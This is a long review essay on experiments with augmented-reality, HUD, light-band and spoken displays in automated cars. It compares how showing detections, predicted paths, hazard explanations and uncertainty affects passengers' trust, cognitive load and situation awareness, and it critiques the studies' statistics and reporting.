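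Viewers gave all these ratings after seeing each version once. In the three-day study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Every drive had the overlay, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the colours. The 50 viewers had also watched six trips without an accident, and Kraus and colleagues had already found that error-free driving builds trust by itself.

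## Showing predicted movements and the planned path

When a pedestrian is coloured red, a passenger can tell that the car has detected them, but not whether it predicts they will cross or whether it will slow down if they do. Predictions and the planned path supply this information, so they might raise trust where colours alone had not, but results in the largest experiments were mixed. Predictions sometimes made the drive harder to follow, and the planned path lowered trust in one study and raised it in another.

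### Eight versions of one drive

In their 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues made eight versions of the film of the busy Ulm street, one for each combination of detection colours, predictions and the planned path, from the plain view to all three at once. They recruited 216 people in the United States and showed each person one version, so about 27 people saw each.

This design lets researchers compare everyone who saw a given graphic with everyone who did not, regardless of what else was on the screen. For predictions, each group has about 108 people. Comparing two individual versions is much less sensitive, because each group has only 27 people and the analysis must correct for 28 possible pairs. No two versions differed significantly in cognitive load, trust or perceived safety. The differences in the table come from the comparisons between larger groups.

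| Graphic | Measure | Without it | With it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Cognitive load (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 | .001 |
| Predictions | Too many graphics (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 | < .001 |
| Predictions | Graphics unnecessarily complex (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.89 | < .001 |
| Predictions | Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 | < .001 |
| Predictions | Car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 | < .001 |
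| Predictions | Car steers perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 | .03 |
| Planned path | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.11 | .001 |

Detection colours had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. They raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the situation, which is one part of the SART questionnaire, but the total SART score did not differ between versions (p = .51). Similar colours had raised the total score in the 2021 experiment with real footage. Each person in that experiment rated the film both with and without colours, which makes a difference easier to detect.

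People who had not seen the detection colours wanted more information about what the car perceived than people who had (5.28 against 4.33 out of 7). People who had not seen predictions also wanted more information of that kind. But predictions lowered viewers' opinion of the car, so what passengers say they want to see is a poor guide to what will help them.

### Why predictions took more effort

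Clutter is one likely reason. The four versions with predictions had average clutter ratings between 3.75 and 4.63, while the four without them had averages between 2.10 and 2.79. Viewers therefore found a street with predictions alone more cluttered than one with both detection colours and the planned path. In a crowded street, predictions add a symbol for nearly every road user, whereas the planned path adds only one row of arrows.

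Colley and colleagues also suggest that predictions increase load by making people examine their own expectations. Viewers can check the red colouring on a pedestrian at a glance, but when they see a dark blue circle, which means that the pedestrian will cross, they may consider whether they agree. Some of the network's predictions were wrong. The experiment cannot separate this effort from that of coping with more symbols, but the increase seems reliable, because load rose by a similar amount with all the graphics on when Jansen and colleagues showed the same film to 76 other people.

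The lower rating for pedestrian recognition may be partly justified, because the circles came from a real network and showed its mistakes. This cannot explain the lower rating for vehicle recognition, because the researchers drew the arrows in front of the vehicles by hand, so the arrows showed nothing about how well a car recognises vehicles. Viewers also rated the steering lower when they saw predictions, although the car moved identically in every version. Colley and colleagues describe this as a possible halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgements of others.

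### Perceived safety depended on the combination

Perceived safety showed a three-way interaction (p = .014), meaning that the effect of one graphic depended on which of the other two were present. The pattern is easiest to follow by looking at what happened when detection colours were added:

- With neither predictions nor the planned path, perceived safety was high both with and without the colours. These two versions had the highest ratings of all.
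- With predictions but no planned path, the colours lowered perceived safety.
- With the planned path but no predictions, the colours also lowered it.
- With both predictions and the planned path, the colours raised it.

Perhaps a complete set of graphics lets people follow the car's reasoning from detecting a pedestrian to planning a manoeuvre, while an incomplete set leaves them with unanswered questions. That would explain why the colours helped when the other two kinds of graphics were present, but not why people felt safer with the path alone than with the path and colours together.

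The evidence for this pattern is also rather weak. All eight averages lay between about 0.8 and 1.6 on a scale from -3 to +3, so viewers felt fairly safe whatever they saw. The study was exploratory, and nobody had predicted this interaction. A new experiment would need to reproduce the interaction before a designer could rely on it.

### Twelve ways to draw a path

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, first tested different ways of drawing paths. They animated a drive of about two minutes through a lively city. Each design showed the car's own path and the predicted paths of other vehicles as a single line, a double line marking the edges of the vehicle, or a cone that widened with distance. Each shape appeared with a colour gradient, with fading, with both or with neither, which made 12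 designs. The gradient and the fading both represented growing uncertainty. A thirteenth version showed no paths.

The 280 participants each saw one version, with 19 to 24 people per version. Trust, cognitive load and perceived safety did not differ significantly between the versions. Average load was between 3.09 and 3.93 out of 20, far below the scores of 10 to 12 in the 2022 experiment, so no display could have reduced it by much.

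This result is better evidence about the choice of design than about whether to show paths at all. Only 21 people saw the version without paths. Colley and colleagues compared all 13 small groups with one another, but did not report a comparison between those 21 people and the other 259 combined. That comparison would have been more likely to detect a benefit common to all the designs. The experiment also could not separate the effect of showing the car's own path from that of showing the predictions, because the two always appeared together.

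Fading made the car's behaviour harder to understand in most designs. One participant thought the double lines could be mistaken for headlights. Colley and colleagues chose the single coloured line for their next experiment, although no design was clearly the best.

### Computed paths on real footage

For the second 2023 experiment, the researchers recorded a real drive using a test vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A person drove, and software calculated the paths afterwards. The cameras recorded in black and white, so another program coloured the footage.

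A neural network forecast six possible paths for each other vehicle over the next three seconds, and the film showed only the most probable one to limit clutter. The network had won a forecasting competition in 2019, but on the competition's data its forecasts of where a vehicle would end up were off by an average of 4.19 metres. The planning software worked out the car's own path by imitating human driving and then adjusting the result for comfort and safety.

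Colley and colleagues randomly assigned 238 people to watch a film with no paths, with the car's planned path, with the predicted paths of other vehicles, or with both. The film lasted nearly seven minutes and included roundabouts and a junction. Some parked vehicles also had predicted paths because they could pull out. No circles appeared over pedestrians.

| Graphic | Measure | Without it | With it | p |
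|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.71 | .004 |
| Planned path | Clear what the car will do next (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.10 | .019 |
| Predictions | Car steers perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.93 | .001 |
| Predictions | Car brakes and accelerates perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 5.67 | .004 |

Neither graphic significantly affected cognitive load. Predictions improved the rating of the car's steering in 2023 but had lowered it in 2022. One difference is that the 2022 predictions covered pedestrians and cyclists, who were the most numerous road users in that street and whose intentions are hardest to judge. The 2023 film showed one line for each vehicle, so viewers had less to read and disagree with.

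Colley and colleagues report in their abstract that showing other vehicles' predicted paths increased perceived safety, but their results section does not support this. The comparison of the four groups gave p = .05, which they describe as not significant. A second test also gave p = .05, but for the car's own path rather than the predictions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one of the graphics made people feel safer, and that graphic is probably not the one named in the abstract.

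### Opposite effects on trust

The planned path lowered trust by 0.43 points in 2022 and raised it by 0.30 points in 2023, on the same two-item questionnaire. Calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 0.17 to 0.69 for the fall and 0.06 to 0.54 for the rise. If the path had the same true effect in both experiments, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Some difference between the experiments probably changed the path's effect.

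That calculation accounts only for trust, but in 2022 the researchers collected about 30 ratings and could test seven effects on each: one for every graphic, one for every pair, and one for all three together. In about 200 tests, roughly ten would be significant by chance even if the graphics had no effect. The results for clutter and pedestrian recognition are much too strong to be among those ten. The trust result would still be significant after a correction for the seven tests on trust, but not after a correction for all 200. Much the same is true of the 2023 result. Trust was a main question in both papers, so the milder correction is fair, but each effect may be smaller than it looks.

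One obvious possible explanation is that the 2022 path was drawn by hand, whereas software calculated the 2023 path from sensor data. But viewers could not know how the path was made, so the method could affect them only through what they saw, such as arrows that slid across the road surface or did not match the car's movement. Neither paper includes a measure of this. The computed path was also not necessarily closer to the car's actual movement, because a person drove and the software only calculated what it would have done. In the 2023 animation, the path followed the car's known route exactly, yet trust did not differ significantly from the version without paths. This suggests that accuracy is not the whole explanation, although the groups were small.

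The scene is a better explanation. At a roundabout, the planned path shows a passenger which exit the car will take. In a crowded street where the car mostly continues ahead, passengers can already guess most of what the path shows, and it may point towards people who are about to cross. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, since the path made the car's next action clearer in 2023 but had no significant effect on clarity in 2022. One person who saw the 2023 film without the graphics wrote that they worried throughout because they did not know where the car was going.

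Another result from 2022 is consistent with this. Viewers found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw the planned path alone than when they saw no path, but clearer when they saw detection colours as well. In a busy street, the reason for a manoeuvre is usually a pedestrian or another vehicle, and a path shown without them may look arbitrary. But the colours did not significantly change the path's effect on trust, so this can be only part of the explanation.

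The instructions may also have mattered. In 2023 the researchers told viewers that the line was the car's planned path, and that blue meant high certainty and red low certainty. Their account of the 2022 procedure mentions a general description of the car but no explanation of the graphics. People may reasonably trust a row of arrows turning from blue to pink less if they do not know what it means. But explaining the colours can also create doubt. One viewer in 2023 wrote that the uncertainty they indicated had raised doubts about whether the car could drive.

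Differences between the participants are a weaker explanation. Both experiments recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The 2022 participants averaged 26 years old and were 74 per cent female, while the 2023 participants averaged 36 and were 51 per cent female. The researchers also excluded 34 per cent of participants in 2023 for failing attention checks, compared with 10 per cent in 2022. These differences could reverse the effect only if the path raised trust among some kinds of people and lowered it among others, and the researchers did not test for this in either paper. Average trust without the path was similar in both experiments.

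Jansen and colleagues also used the 2022 film, in a test with 76 people. Showing all the graphics together, including the planned path, did not significantly change trust. The test compared all the graphics with none, so it does not directly contradict the 2022 result, but it does not support the idea that the path in that film reliably reduces trust. To settle the matter, researchers could put both hand-drawn and computed paths on both films and give every viewer the same explanation.

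Readers who rely on later summaries may miss the conflict between the 2022 and 2023 results on trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, whose first author is Colley, reports that in the 2022 experiment the planned path increased trust and predictions increased cognitive load. The statement about load is correct, but the one about trust is the reverse of the 2022 result and matches the 2023 result. The 2023 paper does not resolve the conflict either, because its discussion compares the rise in trust with the earlier segmentation study rather than the 2022 experiment.

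### What simulator studies add

Simulator studies mostly favour showing the planned path. In the *AR4CAD* study, Müller and colleagues put people in the passenger seat of a simulator and showed them a junction in Ulm where roadside sensors can detect vehicles that a passenger cannot see. In one scene, the car turned right without stopping because it had detected that the road was clear. In the other, it merged into a gap between two vehicles that were hidden at first.

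Each participant saw four versions of each scene, in varying order. One version had all the graphics, and the other three each left out one type. The graphics for planned actions showed white arrows along the car's path, the car's speed and, in the merging scene, the gap it was aiming for. Cones marked other vehicles, including hidden ones, and floating dots marked the area that the roadside sensors covered.

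In the merging scene, average trust was 3.84 out of 5 with all the graphics. It fell below 3 when Müller and colleagues removed either the planned actions or the markings on other vehicles. Ratings of the car's understandability fell further, from 4.34 to below 3 in both cases. In the turning scene, removing the markings on other vehicles reduced trust from 3.59 to 2.82, while removing the planned actions lowered it, but not significantly. The dots showing sensor coverage made no significant difference in either scene.

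These results fit the idea that showing the planned path helps when the car's behaviour would otherwise be puzzling. A passenger who cannot see the crossing traffic has good reason to worry when the car does not stop. In the 2022 film, by contrast, viewers could see most of what the car was responding to.

The study does not show that the graphics raised trust, because participants watched each scene once without graphics but did not rate it. Müller and colleagues left out this comparison because in earlier research almost every display had beaten the plain view, which made it hard to tell the displays apart. People who have just seen a full display may also rate a reduced version lower than they would if they had seen it on its own. The planned path disappeared together with the speed and the gap, so its separate effect is unknown.

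Results were usable for only 17 of the 18 participants, all of whom worked at Bosch, the car-parts and technology company that also employed Müller. They may be unusually receptive to new car technology. Müller and colleagues left predictions of other road users' intentions out of the display because they considered them too uncertain to increase trust, a decision that the 2022 results support.

Von Sawitzky, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trust in fully automated driving*, studied route displays in a virtual-reality driving simulator. According to Müller and colleagues, the study tested five concepts, some with augmented reality and some without. The designs showed the route on a map, on the road, or both, and displaying the car's future manoeuvres increased trust. Unlike the lines in the 2023 experiments, these designs did not indicate uncertainty, and the increase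 in trust might be smaller if they did.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on silent failures, drivers who saw the planned path also trusted the car more. Together with these studies, that finding makes the 2022 result look like the exception. But the studies use different roles, displays and comparisons, so counting them would overstate their agreement. A safer conclusion is that showing the planned path can raise trust when it explains something the passenger could not easily work out, and that the passenger gains less from it when the road already makes the car's next move obvious.

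Evidence on showing predictions is more limited. In *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (2020), 15 people in virtual reality saw whether the car expected pedestrians to cross. They considered this information reasonable and necessary, and the augmented-reality version increased trust. In their 2022 paper, Colley and colleagues suggest that virtual reality may produce stronger effects than video, because the average trust score in the 2020 study was 5.33 and their own scores were around 3. These scores are not directly comparable, because the 2022 scale stopped at 5 and the 2020 study must have used a longer one.

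### Did viewers trust the car too much?

Almost none of the displays in the 2022 experiment earned better ratings than the plain view. Colley and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had accurate expectations of automated cars, or may have relied on the car without understanding it. The researchers conclude that the plain view's high ratings were a sign of overtrust, because participants reported only moderate interest in automated cars and probably knew little about how they work.

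Lack of technical knowledge does not show that people overtrusted the car. Few people can explain how a lift's brakes work, yet most trust lifts about as much as they should. To show overtrust, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of the car's abilities. An average trust score of 3.54 out of 5 among people who saw no planned path is not excessive, given that viewers of the plain film had only seen a car drive through a crowded street without hitting anyone.

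Trust fell significantly with the planned path, which the researchers had drawn themselves without planning software, so the path could not have taught viewers about the limits of such software. The detection colours and pedestrian predictions did come from real networks with real errors, but neither had a significant overall effect on trust. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the graphics had corrected inflated expectations by showing viewers evidence of the software's limits.

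Lower ratings of the car's abilities are more consistent with a correction, at least for pedestrians. But the network used only camera images, while a production car may also use radar and lidar. If viewers learned that this network often misjudged pedestrians, they may have become too pessimistic about cars with better sensors.

Colley and colleagues recommend showing all three kinds of graphics to teach the public about the technology's limits, and letting passengers switch each kind on or off. They write that they found no significant negative effects of the extra information, which is hard to reconcile with the higher load, greater clutter and lower trust in their own results. Letting passengers switch graphics off is easier to defend, since viewers found predictions in particular tiring and cluttered.

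In their 2023 paper, Colley and colleagues give a better basis for judging overtrust. They write that a test of calibration must measure what the automation can do and compare cars with different levels of ability. For example, researchers could show two groups the same film, one with paths predicted by an accurate forecasting network and the other with paths from a poor one. If the graphics calibrate trust, the second group should trust the car less. If both groups trust it equally, the graphics are changing people's impression of the car without helping them judge how well it drives.

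## Hazard explanations: augmented reality against simpler displays

Colours and planned paths stay in view for the whole drive, but a hazard explanation appears only when the car has to react, for example by braking hard because a child has run into the road. Passengers who were reading feel the braking first and may not know the reason for it. An explanation might make this less alarming, and a line of text on a small display, a light or a voice might work just as well as a graphic over the road.

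### An explanatory display in clear weather and fog

In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) tested an explanatory windshield display on 32 people in a virtual city. Participants sat in a driver's seat with a steering wheel that had no effect, and wore tracked glasses so they could lean over to look into a side street. Each took four rides of about three minutes, during which the car had to manoeuvre suddenly because of hazards such as a child stepping out from behind cover or a parked car pulling out late.

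On two of the rides, a basic display showed only the speed, the next turn and trip information. On the other two, the full display added augmented-reality graphics on the street and panels about traffic rules, right of way and the car's estimate of how predictable the situation was. The graphics outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red. At junctions, red arrows on the road showed where other cars were coming from, and a bar marked where the car would stop after braking hard. Participants saw each display once in clear weather and once in fog that limited visibility to about 50 metres.

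Lindemann and colleagues tested participants' situation awareness with a version of SAGAT that paused the rides at set moments. They asked, for example, how many pedestrians were in the scene, why the car had just slowed down and what it would do next. After each ride, participants also rated their own awareness and how they had felt.

| Measure | Clear, basic display | Clear, full display | Fog, basic display | Fog, full display |
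|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness test | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rated situation awareness (1 to 19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| Felt safe (1 to 7) | 4.44 | 5.69 | 3.94 | 5.53 |
| Felt stressed (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.22 | 4.59 | 3.19 |
| Trusted the car (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |

The full display did significantly better than the basic one on every measure in both kinds of weather. For situation awareness, the test scores are better evidence than the SART ratings from the Ulm films.

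However, the display contained some of the answers. One question asked which directions other cars were coming from, which the red arrows showed. Passengers who learn this from an arrow know more about the traffic, but they may not be more aware of things the display leaves unmarked. Half the participants agreed at least slightly that the display had distracted them or kept them from observing the surroundings for themselves, and 22 per cent felt it had blocked their view. Even so, 81 per cent would choose it over a conventional display.

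The trust ratings may partly reflect what people expected of such a display. Before the rides, Lindemann and colleagues asked participants how much they would trust an automated car, then described an explanatory display and asked again. The description alone raised expected trust by 0.86 standard deviations for good weather and 0.81 for bad weather, roughly as much as the full display raised trust on the rides (0.66 in clear weather and 0.95 in fog).

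### Marking what passengers cannot see

When a child crosses the road in daylight, a red outline shows a passenger that the car has detected the child. In fog, the outline may also be the passenger's first sign that a child is there. Because it then adds information about the street as well as the car, one would expect it to improve situation awareness more in fog than in daylight.

Fog also makes it harder to notice the car's mistakes. In clear weather, a passenger can see that the display has failed to outline a cyclist, but a passenger who sees two outlined cars in fog cannot tell whether the system has missed a third. They have to base their trust on the display and earlier experience. Lindemann and colleagues assumed a highly reliable car whose markings people had good reason to trust. With poorer sensors, the same markings could create overtrust that passengers could not correct.

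The test results only weakly support the idea that the full display helps more in fog. Compared with the basic display, it raised scores by 26 percentage points in fog and 20 in clear weather, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .42). Participants nevertheless felt that the full display largely made up for the fog, which lowered their self-rated awareness by 2.4 points with the basic display and only 0.4 with the full one (p = .04).

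With the full display, people were also poor judges of how much they had noticed. Their self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores, and in clear weather, those who rated their perception higher tended to score slightly lower. Lindemann and colleagues argue that a purely subjective gain can still be useful if the car is reliable enough that overreliance is not a serious problem. That is reasonable for a nervous passenger in a very safe car, but the same passenger would feel just as well informed in a less safe car.

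The difference between clear weather and fog may have been small partly because the clear rides also included hazards people could not see, such as pedestrians behind obstacles. Lindemann and colleagues designed the red arrows so that passengers would notice approaching cars without leaning or turning their heads. The display therefore added information about the street in both kinds of weather. Comparing hidden and visible hazards in the same weather would be a better test.

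Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Augmentation as a Means to Increase Trust in Automated Driving Systems*, tested coloured markers on other vehicles with 26 people. According to Lindemann and colleagues, the automated car overtook others on a straight rural road. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, say the simulation was set in fog. Passengers may be nervous when overtaking if they cannot see whether the oncoming lane is free, and a marker on each detected vehicle addresses that worry. Wintersberger and colleagues report that the markers can increase trust and acceptance, though they call these results initial.

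This agrees with the simulator study by Müller and colleagues, in which trust fell when they removed the markings on other vehicles, including vehicles hidden from view. In the Ulm film with coloured road users, by contrast, viewers could already see most of what the software had coloured, and average trust did not change. Showing people what they need to know but cannot see may raise trust more than colouring what they can already see. But the film also differed in showing a real network's mistakes, which could explain the result equally well.

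### One warning in four forms

Lindemann and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the explanation had to be in augmented reality, because the panels and the graphics on the street always appeared together. Colley and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They had reviewed earlier displays and found that every team claimed some increase in trust, but the displays were hard to compare because the teams had used different scenes and shown different information.

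Twenty people took five rides of about three minutes in virtual reality. On every ride, a child chasing a ball, a blind person and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly, and the car braked for each of them. One ride had no display. On each of the others, one of four displays announced the hazard 17 metres in advance:

- The HUD showed a warning triangle and a short text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street", at a fixed position. It was about 20 centimetres wide.
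- The augmented-reality display drew a turquoise circle around the child, with the same text moving along beside it.
- The priority display coloured road users throughout the ride according to how much attention the car was giving them, with red for the highest priority. It added the same text when a hazard appeared.
- The light band, a strip below the windshield and side windows, lit up in the direction of the child and flashed to show that the car was braking. It had no text.

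| Measure | No display | HUD | Augmented reality | Priority colours | Light band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.80 | 5.44 | 5.69 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 6.21 | 6.19 | 5.76 | 5.79 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 5.35 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 6.80 | 3.50 |
| Helped people understand the car's intention (1 to 7) | 2.10 | 6.20 | 6.15 | 6.10 | 5.35 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 69.8 | 88.0 | 84.9 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
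| Preference rank (1 is best) | 4.80 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 3.35 | 2.95 |

All four displays significantly raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, and they did not differ significantly from one another on either measure. The only significant difference in mental demand was that the priority colours required more effort than the HUD. This fits the evidence on clutter, since the colours stayed on throughout the ride. In their discussion, Colley and colleagues describe this difference once as between the light band and the HUD and once as between augmented reality and the priority colours, but neither description matches their results section.

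Three of the displays may have performed so similarly because they all used text. "Vehicle brakes, child on street" gives both the car's action and the reason for it, wherever the words appear. The light band, the only display without text, was significantly worse than the other three at helping people understand the car's intention. The comparison between the HUD and augmented reality therefore mostly tested where to put the same text.

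The hazards also gave augmented reality little chance to show an advantage, because the child, the dog and the blind person were easy to see and the words identified them well enough. In a crowd with six children, the same sentence would not identify the one the car had braked for, but a circle would. Colley and colleagues also suggest that augmented reality could be more useful with more pedestrians. In fog, a passenger would learn from the sentence only that a child was present, while a circle could show where the child was.

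The large gap between having a display and having none may be partly due to the procedure. Everyone experienced all five versions, and people may value a display more when they can compare it with having none. The instructions for the ride without a display also pointed out that nothing would appear in a critical situation. One participant said afterwards that a self-driving car should provide information. People also rated the car's steering higher with augmented reality than without a display (4.65 against 4.00 out of 6), although the steering was identical. In the 2022 Ulm experiment, where each person saw only one version, almost none of the displays did better than the plain view.

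### What a null result from 20 people can show

Colley and colleagues conclude that how a display presents the information plays only a minor part. They chose a sample of 20 participants because they calculated that it would give an 85 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized overall difference among the versions. A difference between two particular displays is harder to detect because, after correction for the ten possible pairs, each comparison has to reach p < .005 instead of p < .05.

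By a rough calculation, a paired t-test with 20 people and the stricter threshold has about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The chance reaches 80 per cent only when the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations. Colley and colleagues used rank-based tests, for which the numbers would differ somewhat, but the experiment could still easily have missed a moderate advantage for augmented reality or for the HUD.

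The averages are more informative than the lack of statistical significance. Average trust was 0.25 points higher with augmented reality than with the HUD, but 1.64 points higher with the HUD than with no display. This suggests that, for these hazards, having an explanation affected trust much more than how it was displayed. Comparing the versions may have exaggerated the larger gap, but that gap would have to be much smaller to change this conclusion.

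To show that two displays are practically equal, researchers would have to choose the smallest difference in trust that matters, say half a point, and then obtain a confidence interval that lies entirely within half a point of zero. Suppose the difference between a person's two trust ratings has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 20 people, the 95 per cent interval around the observed difference of 0.25 would run from about -0.3 to +0.8, which includes both no difference and one large enough to matter. Narrowing the interval to between 0 and 0.5 would take about 90 people.

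Colley and colleagues recommend the HUD for now because it already exists and performed well. This is sensible advice for obvious hazards, since nothing in their results suggests that aligning the text with the child is worth the extra technical difficulty.

### A miniature street and a virtual chauffeur

A display can also explain what the car is doing by showing a small model of the traffic. Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on 30 people who sat in a Volkswagen in a garage, with films of city driving projected on the wall in front of them. A simulated head-up display made the graphics appear to float above the bonnet. One version was a miniature street with the car, nearby objects, traffic lights and warnings. Another was a cartoon chauffeur who looked towards the same objects and reacted to the same dangers. The third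 showed only the car's indicators.

Right after each ride, average trust was 2.9 out of 4 with the miniature street, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the indicators, but the differences were not significant. When people rated all three side by side after the last ride, the order was the same and every difference was significant. Haeuslschmid and colleagues think this is because people had been able to reflect and compare. The change in significance supports the suspicion that comparison makes a display's effect look larger, although the two sets of ratings also used different questions.

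Participants rated perceived safety higher with the miniature street than with the indicators, even right after the ride (3.0 against 2.4, p = .002). Eighteen participants liked the miniature best, six the chauffeur, four the indicators and two no display. Some said they felt safer without any display.

A display showing a miniature street worked badly for the supervising drivers in Zhou and colleagues' study. Passengers have time to match each small vehicle to a real one and don't have to react to anything, so a display that suits them could be a poor choice for a driver. Haeuslschmid and colleagues did not test graphics on the real street, though they suggest doing so as a next step, so their results do not show whether the miniature is as good as augmented reality.

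Adding detail to a HUD does not reliably help either. In *Little Road Driving HUD* (2021), Currano and colleagues compared no HUD, a minimal HUD and a complex HUD in different driving scenes. Situation awareness was lower with a HUD than without, and the effect of complexity depended on the scene and the participant's driving style. The large gain Lindemann and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to other displays and streets. If a HUD helps people with one driving style and hinders people with another, averaging across all participants could hide both effects.

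### Explaining by sound

A spoken explanation does not block the view of the road, and a passenger who is reading a book can still hear it. Three participants in the virtual-reality comparison asked for a sound to accompany the graphics. For passengers who are blind or have low vision, sound may be the only practical way to learn what the car is doing.

In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) showed three six-minute videos of an automated drive to 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. The version with the least information played only sounds that the researchers considered relevant to safety, such as those marking the start and end of the trip. The medium version added sounds for manoeuvres and spoken messages about the route, including the reasons for a detour and for a stop at the scene of an accident. The fullest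 version also described sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the least information, 3.97 with the medium amount and 3.94 with the most. Both larger amounts produced significantly higher trust than the least, and the effect did not differ significantly between sighted people and those with visual impairments. The amount of information also affected perceived safety overall (p = .034), but no two versions differed significantly after correction. Colley and colleagues write in their discussion that information beyond the medium level increases cognitive cost, but they report no significant effect of its amount on cognitive load.

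The results suggest that spoken explanations can raise trust without covering the view. They do not show that sound can replace graphics, because every version included the same dashboard, with a map of nearby road users and text about the car's actions. No version was silent, and none used augmented reality. A direct comparison could present the sentence "Vehicle brakes, child on street" as speech, as text on a HUD and as augmented-reality text beside the child.

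Speech may be better suited to explaining a road closure than a sudden hazard. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds, about as long as it takes to say a short sentence. The explanation would still reassure a passenger who does not have to act, but only after the braking had frightened them. In the 2026 study, the car signalled sudden stops for pedestrians with a short sound and kept speech for slower events, so the rise in trust is little evidence of how spoken warnings would work in an emergency.

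Silence can also be worrying. One sighted participant wrote that if they saw a pedestrian and no sound followed promptly, they might fear that the car had not detected the person. A missing box on the display creates the same doubt, but a display can mark twenty pedestrians at once, too many for a voice to name before the car has passed.

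## Showing uncertainty and recognition errors

A display can show how reliable the car's detections and plans are, so that passengers have to guess less. It would also show that the car is sometimes wrong, which could lower trust. Lower trust would be an improvement if the passenger had trusted the car too much.

### What each kind of display shows about the cause

The simplest display is a symbol that appears when the automation nears its limits. Bars or a number can show degrees of uncertainty, and colour or transparency can show the uncertainty about a particular object or stretch of path. A display can also show the recognition software's raw output, including its mistakes, as the flickering colours in the Ulm films did.

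| Display | What the occupant learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Single symbol | The automation is near a limit | How near, and why |
| Bars or a number | How uncertain the automation is | Which object or condition is responsible |
| Symbol with a named cause | The reason, such as fog or a sharp bend | Which objects the problem affects |
| Colour on an object or path | Which object or part of the path is uncertain | Why it is uncertain |
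| Transparency | The same as with colour, but the faintest graphics are also the easiest to miss | Why it is uncertain |
| Visible recognition errors | Which object the software has missed or misclassified | Whether the mistake affects the driving |

All but the last of these require the car to estimate its own uncertainty. If the software misses a pedestrian and rates a clear road as highly likely, the bars stay full while the car drives towards them. Raw output can still reveal the error, because the pedestrian has no box around them.

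People can also check raw output against the street. Jansen and colleagues cite Woide and colleagues (2022), who found that information about the system supports trust only if people can verify it. A passenger can check the colour on a cyclist by looking at the cyclist, but cannot check whether a reading of four bars out of seven is correct.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display that told drivers why the automation was nearing a limit. Forty drivers supervised a Level 2 car in a simulator once a week for three weeks. For one group, a yellow or red cloud in the instrument cluster showed how close the automation was to a limit, with an icon and a message such as "Limited visibility, take back control". Sounds and steering-wheel vibrations signalled when the driver had to steer.

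When the automation stopped steering in fog, these drivers strayed about 0.3 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.43 metres for drivers with a basic display. (The paper's text swaps the two averages, but the results table and the interpretation agree.) The displays made no significant difference in bends, in traffic jams or on roads without markings. Monsaingeon and colleagues conclude that the fuller interface improved drivers' knowledge of the automation but did not necessarily improve their driving. The sounds and vibrations also make it impossible to tell how much naming the cause contributed.

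### A face that raised trust and bars that lowered it

Two simulator experiments from 2013 seem to disagree about how showing uncertainty affects trust. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed one group of drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear, and gave a second group no information about uncertainty. Both groups did other tasks while the car drove, and sometimes had to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before they would have hit something. They also trusted the automation more, even though they knew more about its fallibility.

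Helldin and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how reliable the automation was. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster, although they also spent longer on other tasks, according to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*. But these drivers trusted the automation less than drivers without the bars. (The same summary by Kunze and colleagues says that the face in the other experiment led to lower times to collision, which is the reverse of what Beller and colleagues report in their abstract.)

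Jansen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not show what caused the uncertainty. The face did not show the cause either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Timing may have mattered more. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so drivers could take its absence as a sign that all was well. The bars presumably stayed in view and kept reminding drivers that the car might fail.

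Both results are also consistent with better-calibrated trust. Suppose a trust rating of 60 out of 100 would match the automation's actual reliability. Accurate information should then raise the trust of drivers who start at 40 and lower that of drivers who start at 80. The takeovers fit this explanation, since drivers who know when the car needs watching can look away for longer and still respond in time. They do not prove it, because any signal that makes drivers look up at the right moment could improve a takeover, even if drivers still trusted the car too much or too little.

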